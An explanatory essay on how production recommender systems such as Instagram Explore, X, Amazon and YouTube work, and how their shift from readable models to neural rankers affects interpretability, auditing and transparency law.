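# How Recommender Systems Became Harder to Interpret: Competition, Neural Rankers and Transparency Law

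## How a production recommender works and what it means to audit one

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a particular user, such as the videos on YouTube's home page, the posts in an Instagram feed, or the products a shop shows next to the one a customer is viewing. People rely on them because there is far more on offer than anyone could look through. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking posts, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

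Since about 2010, the companies that run the largest recommenders have replaced models their engineers could mostly read with neural networks, which turn inputs into predictions through layers of learned numbers that mean nothing individually. Meanwhile, lawmakers, chiefly in the European Union, have begun to require companies to disclose how their recommenders work and submit them to audits. It is unclear whether recommenders built on neural networks can meet these requirements, or whether a company will keep a readable model when an unreadable one earns more. The answers depend heavily on which part of the system someone wants to read, because a recommender contains more than one model.

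### One feed request

When someone opens Explore, the Instagram page for discovering new posts, the system has billions of photos and videos to choose from. Scoring them all would take far too long, so it narrows them down in stages. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes these stages.

The first stage is candidate generation, in which several sources each pull hundreds of items from the pool. Some sources are plain rules, such as "whatever is popular locally". Others look for items similar to those the user has liked, saved or shared before. The most general source is a pair of neural networks called the "two towers". One network takes in only facts about the user and the other only facts about the item, and each produces an embedding, a learned list of numbers. Training moves a user's embedding close to the embeddings of items the user engages with, so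 the system can find candidates by searching for item embeddings near the user's. Instagram can compute the item embeddings once a day and store them, which reduces the computation needed for each search. The method loses some accuracy because neither tower can use facts about the user and the item together, such as how often the user has liked the author's posts. Meta's engineers consider such facts usually the most powerful ones.

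X, formerly Twitter, gathers candidates in much the same way. According to X (2026), one store supplies recent posts from the accounts a user follows, and a two-tower search supplies posts from other accounts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked authors or contain muted words.

The remaining candidates go to the rankers. Explore has a light ranker that orders thousands of candidates and a heavy ranker that scores the top 100 more precisely. Engineers train the light ranker to predict which items the heavy ranker would put at the top, so it approximates the heavy ranker with less computation. The heavy ranker separately predicts how likely the user is to click on an item, like it, or ask to see less of its kind, rather than whether the item is "relevant". X's ranker makes the same sort of prediction for a longer list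 of actions, from likes and replies to blocks and reports.

This makes it harder to find out why a post did *not* appear. If the post dropped out during candidate generation, the heavy ranker never scored it, so studying the heavy ranker won't reveal the reason. Instagram also has many such funnels. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) mentions ranking for the comments that surface in the feed, the notifications that count as important and the people a user might want to tag. "The Instagram algorithm" is a loose name for all of these, so an audit has to choose which to examine.

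### The value formula

The heavy ranker leaves each candidate with a row of probabilities, and nobody can sort a feed by a row. The value formula turns the row into one number by a weighted sum:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(report) × P(report) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this item. Each w is a weight the company sets, positive for actions it wants more of and negative for actions it treats as signs of displeasure.

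*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that X put its working weights online on 13 August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer read the code with AI help, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Suppose a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's provocation compete for the top of a user's feed, and the user and the friend follow each other. The probabilities below are invented and larger than most real ones, since, according to Narayanan, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms.

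| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 20 for friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.127 | 0.427 |
| Stranger's provocation | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.203 | 0.203 |

With a reply weight of 5, the photo scores 0.127 (0.05 for likes plus 0.10 for replies minus 0.023 for reports). The provocation scores 0.203 (0.02 plus 0.30 minus 0.117), so it ranks first, although the user is less likely to like it than the photo and five times as likely to report it. If the company then raises the reply weight to 20 for posts by mutual friends and leaves everything else alone, the photo's reply term grows from 0.10 to 0.40. The two posts change places, although the posts, the user and the ranker's predictions are the same as before.

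The photo would also have ranked higher if the company had left the reply weight at 5 and lowered the report weight below −425. Someone who sees only the feed before and after cannot tell which weight the company changed.

X did make the change in the table. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction) and that X had given it "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). But JOPR reads the code as adding 15 to the base weight of 5, which quadruples it. Bier said that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, though Engadget's reporter did not see that drop in their own feed.

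These weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and the formula contains no count of the likes or reports a post has already received. Some people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so they need a very large weight to affect the score. In the example, a one-in-two-thousand chance of a report lowers the score of the stranger's post by 0.117, about six times what a 4% chance of a like adds.

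The value formula is the most readable part of the system. Anyone with the weights and the probabilities can see that the provocation ranked where it did because of its predicted replies. They cannot see why the ranker estimated the chance of a reply at 6%, and nearly all the complexity of a neural ranker is in how it computes that estimate.

The sum does not settle the final order either. On X, according to JOPR, a second post from the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%, which would lower the provocation's score to 0.152, still ahead of the photo under the old weight. The system picks 50 posts for 35 places because checks for spam, violence and similar content run after ranking and remove some. Advert placement can then reorder the rest. A post's position therefore depends partly on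 its author's other recent posts and on which adverts have to be placed next to suitable content.

### How engineers test a change

Explore has hundreds of settings like this, and its engineers choose them by running A/B tests. They randomly assign users to the old or new version of the system, then compare what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

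Such results are *online* results, because real users are responding to what the new version shows them. An *offline* measure uses records the company already holds. Engineers hide some past behaviour from the model and check how well the model predicts it. Meta's engineers say that an offline tuning experiment takes hours to set up, while the online equivalent takes weeks, and that an automated online search for good settings sometimes takes more than a month.

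Offline and online results can disagree. The records cover only items that the old system showed, so they contain little data on the items that a new system would newly favour. People also pay more attention to items at the top, which can lead a model to overestimate how much they like those items. Meta's engineers try to learn from past experiments how a change in an offline measure translates into a change online, and they note that this requires a strong correlation between the two. Online figures may also cover only some users. Meta (2026) reports that a new advert ranker on Instagram raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 3% and click-through by 5%, but these figures are "for targeted users", not for Instagram as a whole.

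Most A/B tests are too short to detect slow effects. In one of its rare long tests, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Narayanan argues that no A/B test could measure harm to a whole society, even in theory. The method assumes that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. If a ranking change damages an election, it affects both test groups, so comparing them doesn't reveal the harm.

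Companies give a lot of weight to what the tests measure. In early 2021, Facebook trained a model to demote posts that surveyed users had called "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version.

### What there is to know about a recommender

"How does the algorithm work?" can be a request for at least four kinds of knowledge:

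- what the system aims at, meaning the actions that the company has set it to maximise and the weight on each
- how the model turns its inputs into a score
- why this user saw this item
- what the system does to a population, for instance whether it spreads false stories faster than true ones

Engineers mostly need to know how the model arrives at scores so they can find faults and improve it. Users tend to ask about a single item, and those who post also ask why nobody is seeing their posts. Outside researchers usually ask about populations of users. Regulators need some of all three kinds of information because they have to know what a company has set its system to do and whether the consequences break a law.

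*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can see from the model itself why it gave a score. The survey *Explainable Recommendation* (Zhang and Chen, 2020) names linear models and decision trees as the standard examples of interpretable models. Logistic regression is a linear model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, are harder to interpret.

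When a model is not interpretable, a company can still use a separate method to produce a *post-hoc explanation* of a decision after it is made. Zhang and Chen liken this to the way people sometimes decide first and find their reasons later. Such an explanation may be wrong. Its *faithfulness* is how well it matches what the model actually computed. For example, a label under the stranger's provocation might read "because you follow politics". If the ranker would have given the post the same score for a user with no interest in politics, the label is unfaithful, even if it sounds plausible. Checking this requires enough access to the model to change the input and see whether the score changes. Users don't have that access, and an explanation can please them without being faithful. Narayanan notes that Netflix and Spotify found recommendations more persuasive when they came with a reason,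 so companies have a commercial motive to give reasons even if those reasons are not true.

*Transparency* means disclosure, whether or not anyone can interpret the model. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description of Explore, discloses that a two-tower network passes the top 100 items to a more complex network, which ranks them by how likely the user is to engage. This informs users about the system but doesn't give anyone enough detail to calculate an item's score.

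An *audit* is a check, by insiders or outsiders, of whether a system behaves as somebody claims or as a rule requires. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats auditability and explainability as separate requirements. This makes sense because an auditor can count how many posts from strangers a feed contains without understanding how the ranker chose them. Interpretability starts to matter when the count looks wrong and someone has to find the cause.

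### Open in one respect, closed in another

These are different kinds of knowledge, so a company can supply one while withholding or lacking another. When Twitter published its value formula in 2023, outsiders learned a good deal about what the system was designed to optimize. But they could not run the trained models, which Twitter withheld on privacy grounds. As Narayanan pointed out in a commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, this meant they could not explain why a given user had seen a given tweet, or why some kinds of content spread and others did not.

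Even Facebook's engineers, who knew every weight in their value formula, did not foresee the effect of counting a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. It left the weight on comments high, and Narayanan thinks it quite possible that this backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments. He adds that outsiders cannot be sure without more internal documents.

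Sometimes the effect is also visible but its cause is unclear. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that X's feed served more ragebait to people who call themselves Democrats, and that the exact reason is unclear. There may be no written rule behind such an effect. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, a researcher argues that X's feed could lean towards right-wing populists without any programmer writing that in. On this account, their posts draw a disproportionate share of angry replies, so a ranker that learns from replies will favour them. Someone checking the source code for bias would find an instruction to predict replies, but the lean would be in the numbers the ranker had learned.

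## What the earlier rankers let people check

Rankers that came before neural networks also learned from what users did, and could pick up biases that no programmer had written in. But someone who had the model could trace the arithmetic behind a score back towards its inputs, though how far depended on the model's design.

### Tracing a recommendation to past purchases

*Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) describes how Amazon chose products to suggest using item-to-item collaborative filtering. Collaborative filtering uses patterns in many people's behaviour and needs no description of the items. Earlier versions of the method looked for customers similar to the user and suggested what they had bought. Amazon had more than 29 million customers, too many to search while a page loaded, so it compared products instead.

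For each product, the program went through everyone who had bought it, noted what else they had bought, and computed how similar the product was to each of those others. A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which for simple purchase records comes to:

similarity(A, B) = customers who bought both / √(buyers of A × buyers of B)

Amazon built a table of similar products in advance. When a customer arrived, the system looked up the products most similar to those the customer had bought or rated and combined them into a list of recommendations.

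Suppose a customer has bought a tent and a headlamp, and the shop is considering whether to suggest a camping stove. In this invented example, 400 people have bought the stove, 100 the tent and 900 the headlamp. Sixty bought both the stove and the tent, and sixty bought both the stove and the headlamp.

- Tent: 60 / √(400 × 100) = 0.30
- Headlamp: 60 / √(400 × 900) = 0.10

If the shop adds the similarities, the stove scores 0.40, and three quarters of that comes from the tent. The headlamp counts for less because so many people buy headlamps anyway. If the tent was a present and the customer removes it from their purchase history, the score drops to 0.10. Anyone with the purchase records can also recount the sixty buyers.

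Amazon showed customers some of this on a page where they could rate their previous purchases and see why the shop had recommended an item. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), explain that comparing items works better for explaining recommendations than comparing people, because users recognise things they liked before but usually don't know the people whose tastes supposedly match theirs. Still, a recommendation can be traced only as far as the purchase records, which don't show why people who buy tents also buy stoves. Zhang and Chen call the method only "somewhat explainable", since an average user would struggle with the calculation.

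Greg Linden, who had designed Amazon's algorithm, noted in *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation algorithm* (2011) that YouTube had adopted a variant of it around 2010, replacing a method based on random walks. *The YouTube video recommendation system* (Davidson, Liebald and colleagues, 2010) describes the new system, which relied on co-visitation, a count of how often people watched two videos in the same session. The system then divided that count by the product of the two videos' overall view counts, so that a very popular video would not seem related to everything.

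Recommendations began from "seed" videos that the user had watched or liked. The system collected videos related to the seeds, then videos related to those, and recorded which seed had led to each candidate. YouTube showed users which seed video had triggered a recommendation, so they could tell how the recommended video had become a candidate. The video's position in the list also depended on a weighted sum of other signals, such as its popularity and its fit with the user's history, but users could not see the weights.

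### Splitting the score of an advert

Google had a different problem with search adverts. An auction decided which adverts to show and what each advertiser paid, and it needed an estimate of the probability that the user would click. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe the logistic regression that supplied it:

P(click) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

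Each x is a feature, such as whether a certain word appears in the search, and each w is the weight that training has given it. The function σ converts the sum into a probability. Here is an invented example for one advert:

| Feature | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|
| Starting value for all adverts | −3.5 |
| The search contains "running shoes" | +1.2 |
| The advert's text contains "sale" | +0.4 |
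| The search comes from Canada | −0.3 |
| The advert belongs to this shop | +0.2 |
| **Sum** | **−2.0** |

σ(−2.0) is 11.9%, so the model predicts that about one in eight users would click. The split is exact. The contributions add up to the sum with nothing left over, and they are the same numbers that the model used, so faithfulness is not in question.

The split holds for the sum but not for the percentage. Without the search term, the prediction would fall 8.0 points, from 11.9% to 3.9%. Without "sale", it would fall 3.6 points, to 8.3%. Removing both would lower it to 2.7%, a drop of 9.3 points rather than 11.6, because σ flattens as it approaches zero. An engineer who reports that the search term "added eight points" therefore has to say what else was present.

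Google's model had billions of weights, but each prediction used only a few hundred of them, because nearly all the features were zero for any given search and advert. Nearly all the weights also lay between −2 and +2. An engineer could list the few hundred contributions, sort them by size and look for any that made no sense.

Google's engineers could also use the features to judge how far to trust a prediction. During training, the system kept a counter for each feature, which grew as the system learned from more examples with that feature. From these counters, McMahan and colleagues computed an "uncertainty score", an upper limit on how much one more example could move the sum. An advert with mostly rare features got a high score. The team tested the score on artificial clicks, generated from a model whose click rates they knew, and found that high scores went with large errors.

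After the logistic regression, the system applied a calibration layer, a curve that adjusted predictions that were too high or too low on some slice of the data. The curve never sloped downwards, so it could not reverse the order of two predictions it corrected, but anyone explaining the final percentage had to include it.

Google also tried feature hashing, which would have made the model harder to interpret. Hashing saves memory by assigning features to a limited number of slots, so unrelated features can end up sharing a weight. The team could not go below several billion slots without losing accuracy, so the saving was too small to be useful, and it "preferred to maintain interpretable (non-hashed) feature vectors". This is weak evidence that Google valued interpretability for its own sake, because hashing would have saved so little memory.

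### Boosted trees and partial dependence plots

Logistic regression gives a feature the same weight whatever the other features are. If the word "sale" attracts clicks on adverts for shoes but puts people off adverts for surgeons, an engineer has to notice this and add a combined feature by hand. Decision trees can learn such combinations from the data. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and ends in a "leaf" that holds a number. In gradient-boosted trees, each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it, and an item's score is the sum of the numbers in the leaves it reaches.

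Zhou, Li and Zhao (2017) name one such model, LambdaMART, among the most important in search ranking at Bing, Yahoo and Yandex. Google Search relied more on signals its engineers had built by hand.

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He et al., 2014) describes how Facebook, which had over a million active advertisers, combined the two kinds of model to predict clicks on adverts. The trees ran first, and each leaf became a feature in a logistic regression, which learned a weight for it. The combination outperformed either model alone by more than 3%.

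A score from this hybrid still splits exactly into one term for each tree, but each term belongs to a rule that can combine several features. One leaf might stand for "has clicked on this advertiser before *and* has seen this advert fewer than three times", with a weight of +0.6. The model doesn't specify how much of the 0.6 is due to the earlier click. Dividing it between the two conditions requires a convention, and different conventions give different answers. The same feature will also appear in many other trees, combined with different features. The models that He and colleagues tested had up to 2,000 trees, with as many as 12 leaves each.

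Engineers therefore relied on summaries such as feature importance, which adds up how much the questions about each feature reduced the model's error in training. At Facebook, the top ten features accounted for about half of the total importance, and the last 300 for less than 1%. Engineers can use feature importance to decide which features to maintain, but it doesn't show whether a higher value of a feature raises or lowers the score.

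A partial dependence plot does show that, at least on average. To draw one for price in a shop's ranker, an engineer takes a sample of past records, overwrites the price in every record with €20, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. The engineer repeats this for €30, €40 and so on, then plots the averages:

PD(v) = average over records k of f(price = v, other features of record k)

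If the curve rises with price when people expected it to fall, something is probably wrong with the data or the training. Airbnb's engineers used plots like this on their own boosted trees.

The averages are exact for the chosen sample, since every score comes from the real model, but they can still be badly misleading about individual scores. Suppose half of the shop's users are bargain hunters, whose scores fall from 0.6 to 0.2 as the price rises from €20 to €80. The other half take a high price as a sign of quality, and their scores rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The average is 0.4 at both prices. If the two effects also cancel at the prices in between, the plot is a flat line, and price looks irrelevant even though it changes every user's score by 0.4.

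Overwriting one feature can also create records that never occur, such as a €20 laptop. The trees still score it, and that score goes into the average.

### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation replaced named features with learned factors. It learns an embedding of these factors for each user and item, and predicts a preference by multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding the results. Training chooses whatever factors predict best. One of them might loosely track how much action a film contains, but nothing in the training requires it to. Zhang and Chen remark that a company can hardly tell users it recommends an item only because the item got a higher prediction score.

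Matrix factorization came to be preferred for its accuracy. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) reported that the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, had shown it to be superior to classic neighbourhood methods, the family that includes item-to-item filtering. Koren and Bell later described it as a first choice in a field that neighbourhood methods "used to dominate". But its advantage wasn't uniform. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (Meyer, 2012) compared the two approaches at Orange, a telecoms company that had run a neighbourhood recommender since 2007. Meyer found that they did well on different groups of users and items, and that neighbourhood methods were very competitive when they used a good similarity measure.

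Hu and colleagues tested both on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 television set-top boxes. They ranked all the programmes for each user, then checked how far down the list they had placed the shows that the user watched the following week. They left out shows the user had already seen. A random list would put the remaining shows 50% of the way down on average. Ranking by popularity put them at 16.46%, the item-to-item method at 10.74%, and matrix factorisation with 200 factors at 8.35%. Accuracy kept improving as they added factors, so they recommended using as many as the computers could handle.

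They also found a way to explain the predictions. Their training method alternates between two steps: it holds the items' factors fixed and solves for the users', then does the reverse. With the items fixed, the best factors for a user have an exact formula:

user's factors = W × (c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + …)

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the factors of the shows that the user has watched. Each c is a confidence that grows with how much of the show they watched, and W is a grid of numbers computed for that user. Since the user's factors are built from the watched shows, the prediction can be rewritten as a sum over those shows:

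predicted preference for show i = Σ s(i, j) × cⱼ, over every watched show j

The term s(i, j) is the similarity of shows i and j "from u's viewpoint", where u is the user, so two users can get different similarities for the same pair of shows.

When the model recommended *Spider-Man* to one viewer, the five largest terms in the prediction came from the *Batman* and *Superman* series, *Pinky and the Brain*, *Power Rangers* and *The Legend of Tarzan*. These shows made up only 40% of the prediction, although they look like a sensible explanation. For the viewer's other two recommendations, the top five made up 36% and 35%. The full breakdown is exact, but a user who sees only five titles is missing more than half of it.

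The terms are also harder to use than the ones in the camping example. There, removing the tent left the headlamp's 0.10 unchanged. In this model, W depends on everything the user has watched, so deleting *Batman* changes the similarities of all the remaining shows, and the prediction won't fall by exactly *Batman*'s term. To find the actual effect, an engineer has to recompute the user's factors without it. The similarity of *Batman* to *Spider-Man* also comes from unnamed factors, so nobody can check it by counting the people who watched both.

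Even when a recommendation can be traced exactly to a viewing record, that record may not reflect what the viewer likes. Televisions stay on after people fall asleep, so Hu and colleagues halved the weight of the third show after a channel change and cut the weight of the fifth by 99%. They valued explanations partly for debugging, because an engineer could trace a strange recommendation to a strange input.

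### Were these models ever readable as a whole?

The big companies had lost interpretability before they deployed any neural rankers, at least by the standard Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) use in *Interpretable Deep Learning*. They count only three kinds of model as fully interpretable "without too much controversy": a limited number of rules, a decision tree of limited depth, and a sparse linear model, meaning one with few non-zero weights. They add that even a set of rules can become too complex for a person to understand. Nobody read through Google's billions of weights or could keep 2,000 trees in mind.

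Correlated features make the objection stronger. Suppose that nearly everyone who types "running" also types "shoes". Training might give the two words weights of 1.2 and 0, or 0.6 each, or 2.0 and −0.8. All three versions make the same prediction whenever the words appear together. In the third, "shoes" seems to put people off clicking, but only because of how training happened to split the total weight between the two words. A weight of zero can also mislead. An auditor who finds no weight on a user's postcode can't conclude that the model ignores where people live, since other features may carry the same information.

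I think the objection is right about the whole model and wrong about single scores.

 

A person could still trace why an older ranker gave a particular score, to different degrees:

| Design | Exact | Only approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Item-to-item filtering | Each past purchase's share of a score, and the counts behind it | The need or taste that links two products |
| Logistic regression | Each feature's share of the sum | What a weight means when features overlap |
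| Boosted trees | The rule each tree applied, and what it added | One feature's share of a score, or its general effect |
| Matrix factorisation | Each past action's share of a prediction | The effect of deleting an action, if read from its share |

Some other exact checks did not depend on the ranker's design. Engineers can change an input and rerun any ranker, including a neural one. They can also measure errors on slices of the data, as Google did by country, search topic and page layout because a good average could hide a bad result in one country. A company that moved to neural networks could keep both checks, but it risked losing the exact split of a score into parts that a person could name.

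Only company insiders could make most of these checks. Amazon's customers and YouTube's users could see a reason for their own recommendations, but Google's weights and Facebook's trees were not public, so outside researchers could not have used them, however readable they were.

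## How neural rankers replaced them, 2015 to 2026

The change happened over about ten years, through several designs, each of which removed something engineers had been able to look up. The weights on named features disappeared first, followed by many of the hand-made features. Since 2025, a few systems have also dropped the separate stages of the pipeline.

### Weights without names

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube rebuilt its recommender around two neural networks. The first narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, and the second ranks them.

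The first network has an embedding for every video. To represent a user, it averages the embeddings of the videos they have watched, does the same for their searches, and adds facts such as where they are. Several hidden layers then turn all of this into a single embedding for the user. The probability that the user will watch video i next is:

P(i) = e^(u·vᵢ) / (e^(u·v₁) + e^(u·v₂) + …)

Here u is the user's embedding, each v is a video's embedding, and the dot is the same product of two embeddings that matrix factorisation uses. The denominator sums over all the videos, so the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the embeddings and the layers so that the videos people watched next get high probabilities. The system then finds candidates by searching for the videos with the largest u·v, as with Instagram's two towers.

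YouTube's 2010 system recorded which seed video had led to each candidate, but the network keeps no such record because it averages all the videos in a user's history together. Matrix factorisation also blended a user's history, but Hu and colleagues could still rewrite its predictions exactly as a sum over the shows a person had watched, which isn't possible with the network's hidden layers.

A hidden layer is a row of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and, in YouTube's networks, replaces a negative result with zero. Because of this cut-off, a feature has no fixed effect on the score. For example, an invented network might have two yes-or-no inputs: c, whether the user has watched the channel before, and n, whether the video is new.

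- unit 1 = max(0, c + n − 1)
- unit 2 = max(0, c − n)
- score = 2 × unit 1 + unit 2

Videos from an unfamiliar channel score 0, whether they are new or old. From a familiar channel, an old video scores 1 and a new one scores 2. So being new raises a video's score only if the channel is familiar. Boosted trees can learn the same pattern, but they store it as a rule with the feature names in it. In this network, somebody has to work the rule out from the weights, which is easy with two units but impractical with hundreds of inputs and several layers.

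YouTube's ranking network ends in a logistic regression, so an engineer could still list the terms of the final sum. But each term would correspond to a unit in the last hidden layer, such as "unit 212", rather than to a readable feature like "the search contains 'running shoes'" in Google's advert model.

Engineers at YouTube still chose most of the ranker's inputs. It used hundreds of features, and the team spent "considerable engineering resources" creating them. Some had a purpose that was easy to understand. A model trained on old records tends to be biased towards the past, so YouTube included the age of each training example as a feature and set it to zero when making recommendations, according to *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of the work on the blog The Morning Paper. The team found it hardest to represent the order of a user's past actions and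 how those actions relate to the video being scored.

### From clicks to watch time

YouTube wanted to rank videos by expected watch time, because ranking by clicks favoured videos that people opened and then abandoned. Logistic regression predicts a yes or a no, so the engineers changed how much each training example counted. Each example was a video shown to a user. They weighted it by watch time if the user clicked, and gave it a weight of one otherwise.

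To see why this works, suppose that N showings look identical to the model, and that k of them led to clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ. If the model gives them all the probability p, its training error is:

error = −(T₁ + … + Tₖ) × log p − (N − k) × log(1 − p)

The error is lowest where its slope is zero, which is at:

p / (1 − p) = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The left side is the odds. Now write E[T] for the average watch time per showing, counting a showing without a click as zero, and P for the click rate, k/N. Dividing the top and bottom of the right side by N gives:

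odds = E[T] / (1 − P) ≈ E[T] × (1 + P)

When few showings lead to a click, P is close to zero and the odds are close to the expected watch time. The odds are also easy to compute, since they equal e raised to the power of the network's final sum.

Here are two invented videos, each shown 1,000 times:

| | Clicks | Average minutes per click | Odds | True minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
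| Misleading title | 60 | 0.5 | 30 / 940 = 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Lecture | 20 | 5 | 100 / 980 = 0.102 | 0.100 |

The lecture ranks first even though the misleading video gets three times as many clicks. The approximation overstates expected watch time more as the click rate rises, so of two videos with equal expected watch time, the one with more clicks has a small advantage. If half of all showings led to a click, the odds would be twice the true expected watch time.

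With this method, readers can't treat the model's output, p, as a click rate, as they often can with a logistic regression. For the lecture, p is 9.3%, although only 2% of showings led to a click. If YouTube measured watch time in seconds instead of minutes, p would be 86%.

### A linear part beside the network

Google Play kept some named weights when it adopted a neural network. Its previous ranker was a logistic regression with many cross features, which equal 1 only if all their conditions hold, such as "the user has installed Netflix AND the shop is showing them Pandora". *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) calls such linear models "simple, scalable and interpretable". But they learn nothing about pairs of apps that never appeared together in the training data, unless engineers add broader cross features by hand, such as one that pairs video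 apps with music apps.

Embeddings can cover unseen pairs, but they have the opposite fault. They produce a non-zero prediction for every pair, including niche apps that have nothing to do with most of what people have installed. Cheng and colleagues therefore put both kinds of model into one formula:

P(install) = σ(wide sum + deep sum + b)

The wide sum adds named features and crosses, each multiplied by its own weight, and b is a constant. For the deep sum, the model looks up a 32-number embedding for each categorical feature, such as the user's language. It joins these embeddings and the numerical features into a list of about 1,200 numbers, then passes the list through three hidden layers.

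A score from this model is still an exact sum of the wide part's named terms and one unnamed term from the deep part. But the named weights no longer mean what they did in a purely linear model, because the two parts train together and the wide part only has to correct the deep part's mistakes, which takes a small number of crosses. Suppose the Netflix and Pandora cross would have a weight of +1.0 in a purely linear model. If the deep part already adds 1.3 for that pair, the cross ends up with a weight of −0.3. An engineer who read only the wide part would conclude that people with Netflix are less likely to install Pandora, when the full model predicts that they are more likely to.

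Someone also had to decide which features went into which part, a step that the survey *Deep Learning based Recommender System* (2017) calls important. *DeepFM* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2018), which covered deployment in Huawei's app market, removed both that decision and the hand-made crosses by replacing the wide part with a factorisation machine. This gives every feature an embedding and uses the product of two embeddings as the weight for that pair. An engineer can still calculate the weight for Netflix and Pandora, but can't correct it separately, because any change to Netflix's embedding also changes its weight with every other feature.

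### Which past actions count

Alibaba's advert ranker had no hand-made crosses either. Zhou, Song and colleagues designed it to fix a problem with the kind of averaging that YouTube used (*Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction*, 2017). They give the example of a young mother who has recently looked at a woollen coat, T-shirts, earrings, a tote bag, a leather handbag and a children's coat. When the ranker scores an advert for a new handbag, the two bags matter most, but an average gives every item the same weight whatever the advert is.

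The Deep Interest Network computes a different summary of the user for each advert:

summary for advert A = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + …

Each e is the embedding of an item the user has looked at, and each a is a relevance weight that a small neural network computes from that item and the advert. The weights do not have to add up to one, so for a shopper who has looked at nine garments and one gadget, a T-shirt advert produces a larger total than a phone advert. If the weights had to add up to one, the shopper could seem equally interested in both.

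The relevance weights seem to restore some of the interpretability that earlier designs had lost. Alibaba's engineers plotted them for one user and found that the items most relevant to the advert had the highest weights. A label such as "because you looked at a leather handbag" would need more evidence than this plot, because a relevance weight is not a share of the score. Suppose, for simplicity, that each embedding is a single number, 0.1 for the handbag and 2.0 for the coat. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the handbag adds 0.08 to the summary and the coat adds 0.40. The summary then passes through hidden layers of 200 and 80 units along with the model's other inputs, and a large term in it could raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference. To check the label, an engineer would have to delete the handbag from the history and run the model again.

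The engineers also plotted the embeddings of 900 products from nine categories, and products from the same category were mostly close together. So an engineer can learn something about a product from its neighbours, even though the individual numbers in its embedding mean nothing.

### Every pair of features

In 2019 Facebook published the code for a general design of this kind. Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems*, named it DLRM after the first four words of their title. It works in four steps:

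1. The model looks up an embedding for each categorical feature.
2. A "bottom" network turns all the numerical features together into one more list of numbers, of the same length.
3. The model multiplies every pair of lists, entry by entry, and adds up each result.
4. A "top" network takes in those products, along with the list from step 2, and produces a probability.

One of the public advert-click datasets that the team prepared for testing has 26 categorical and 13 numerical features. Each categorical feature gets its own list, and the bottom network blends all 13 numerical features into one more, which makes 27 lists and 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 products. A factorisation machine would add up the products, so an engineer could see what each pair contributed. DLRM feeds them into its top network instead. The engineer can still name the two features behind a product of two categorical lists, but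 cannot tell from the product whether the pair raised or lowered the score. When a product involves the blended list, the engineer cannot tell which numerical features contributed to it either.

### From features to raw actions

People in the field now use "DLRM" for any ranker that feeds embeddings and hand-made numerical features into a neural network. These rankers can have thousands of features, most of them made by hand from records of what users did. A typical feature is the share of videos on a given topic that a user has clicked on in the past. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, a 2024 paper from Meta, Zhai, Liao and colleagues set out to replace these rankers.

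Engineers had already tried feeding the records in directly. Alibaba's team tested a network that processed a user's behaviour in order, found no improvement, and suspected that people jump between interests too abruptly for the order to help. A year later, *Deep Interest Evolution Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2018) added layers that track how an interest changes over time. Such models usually remained one component of a larger ranker.

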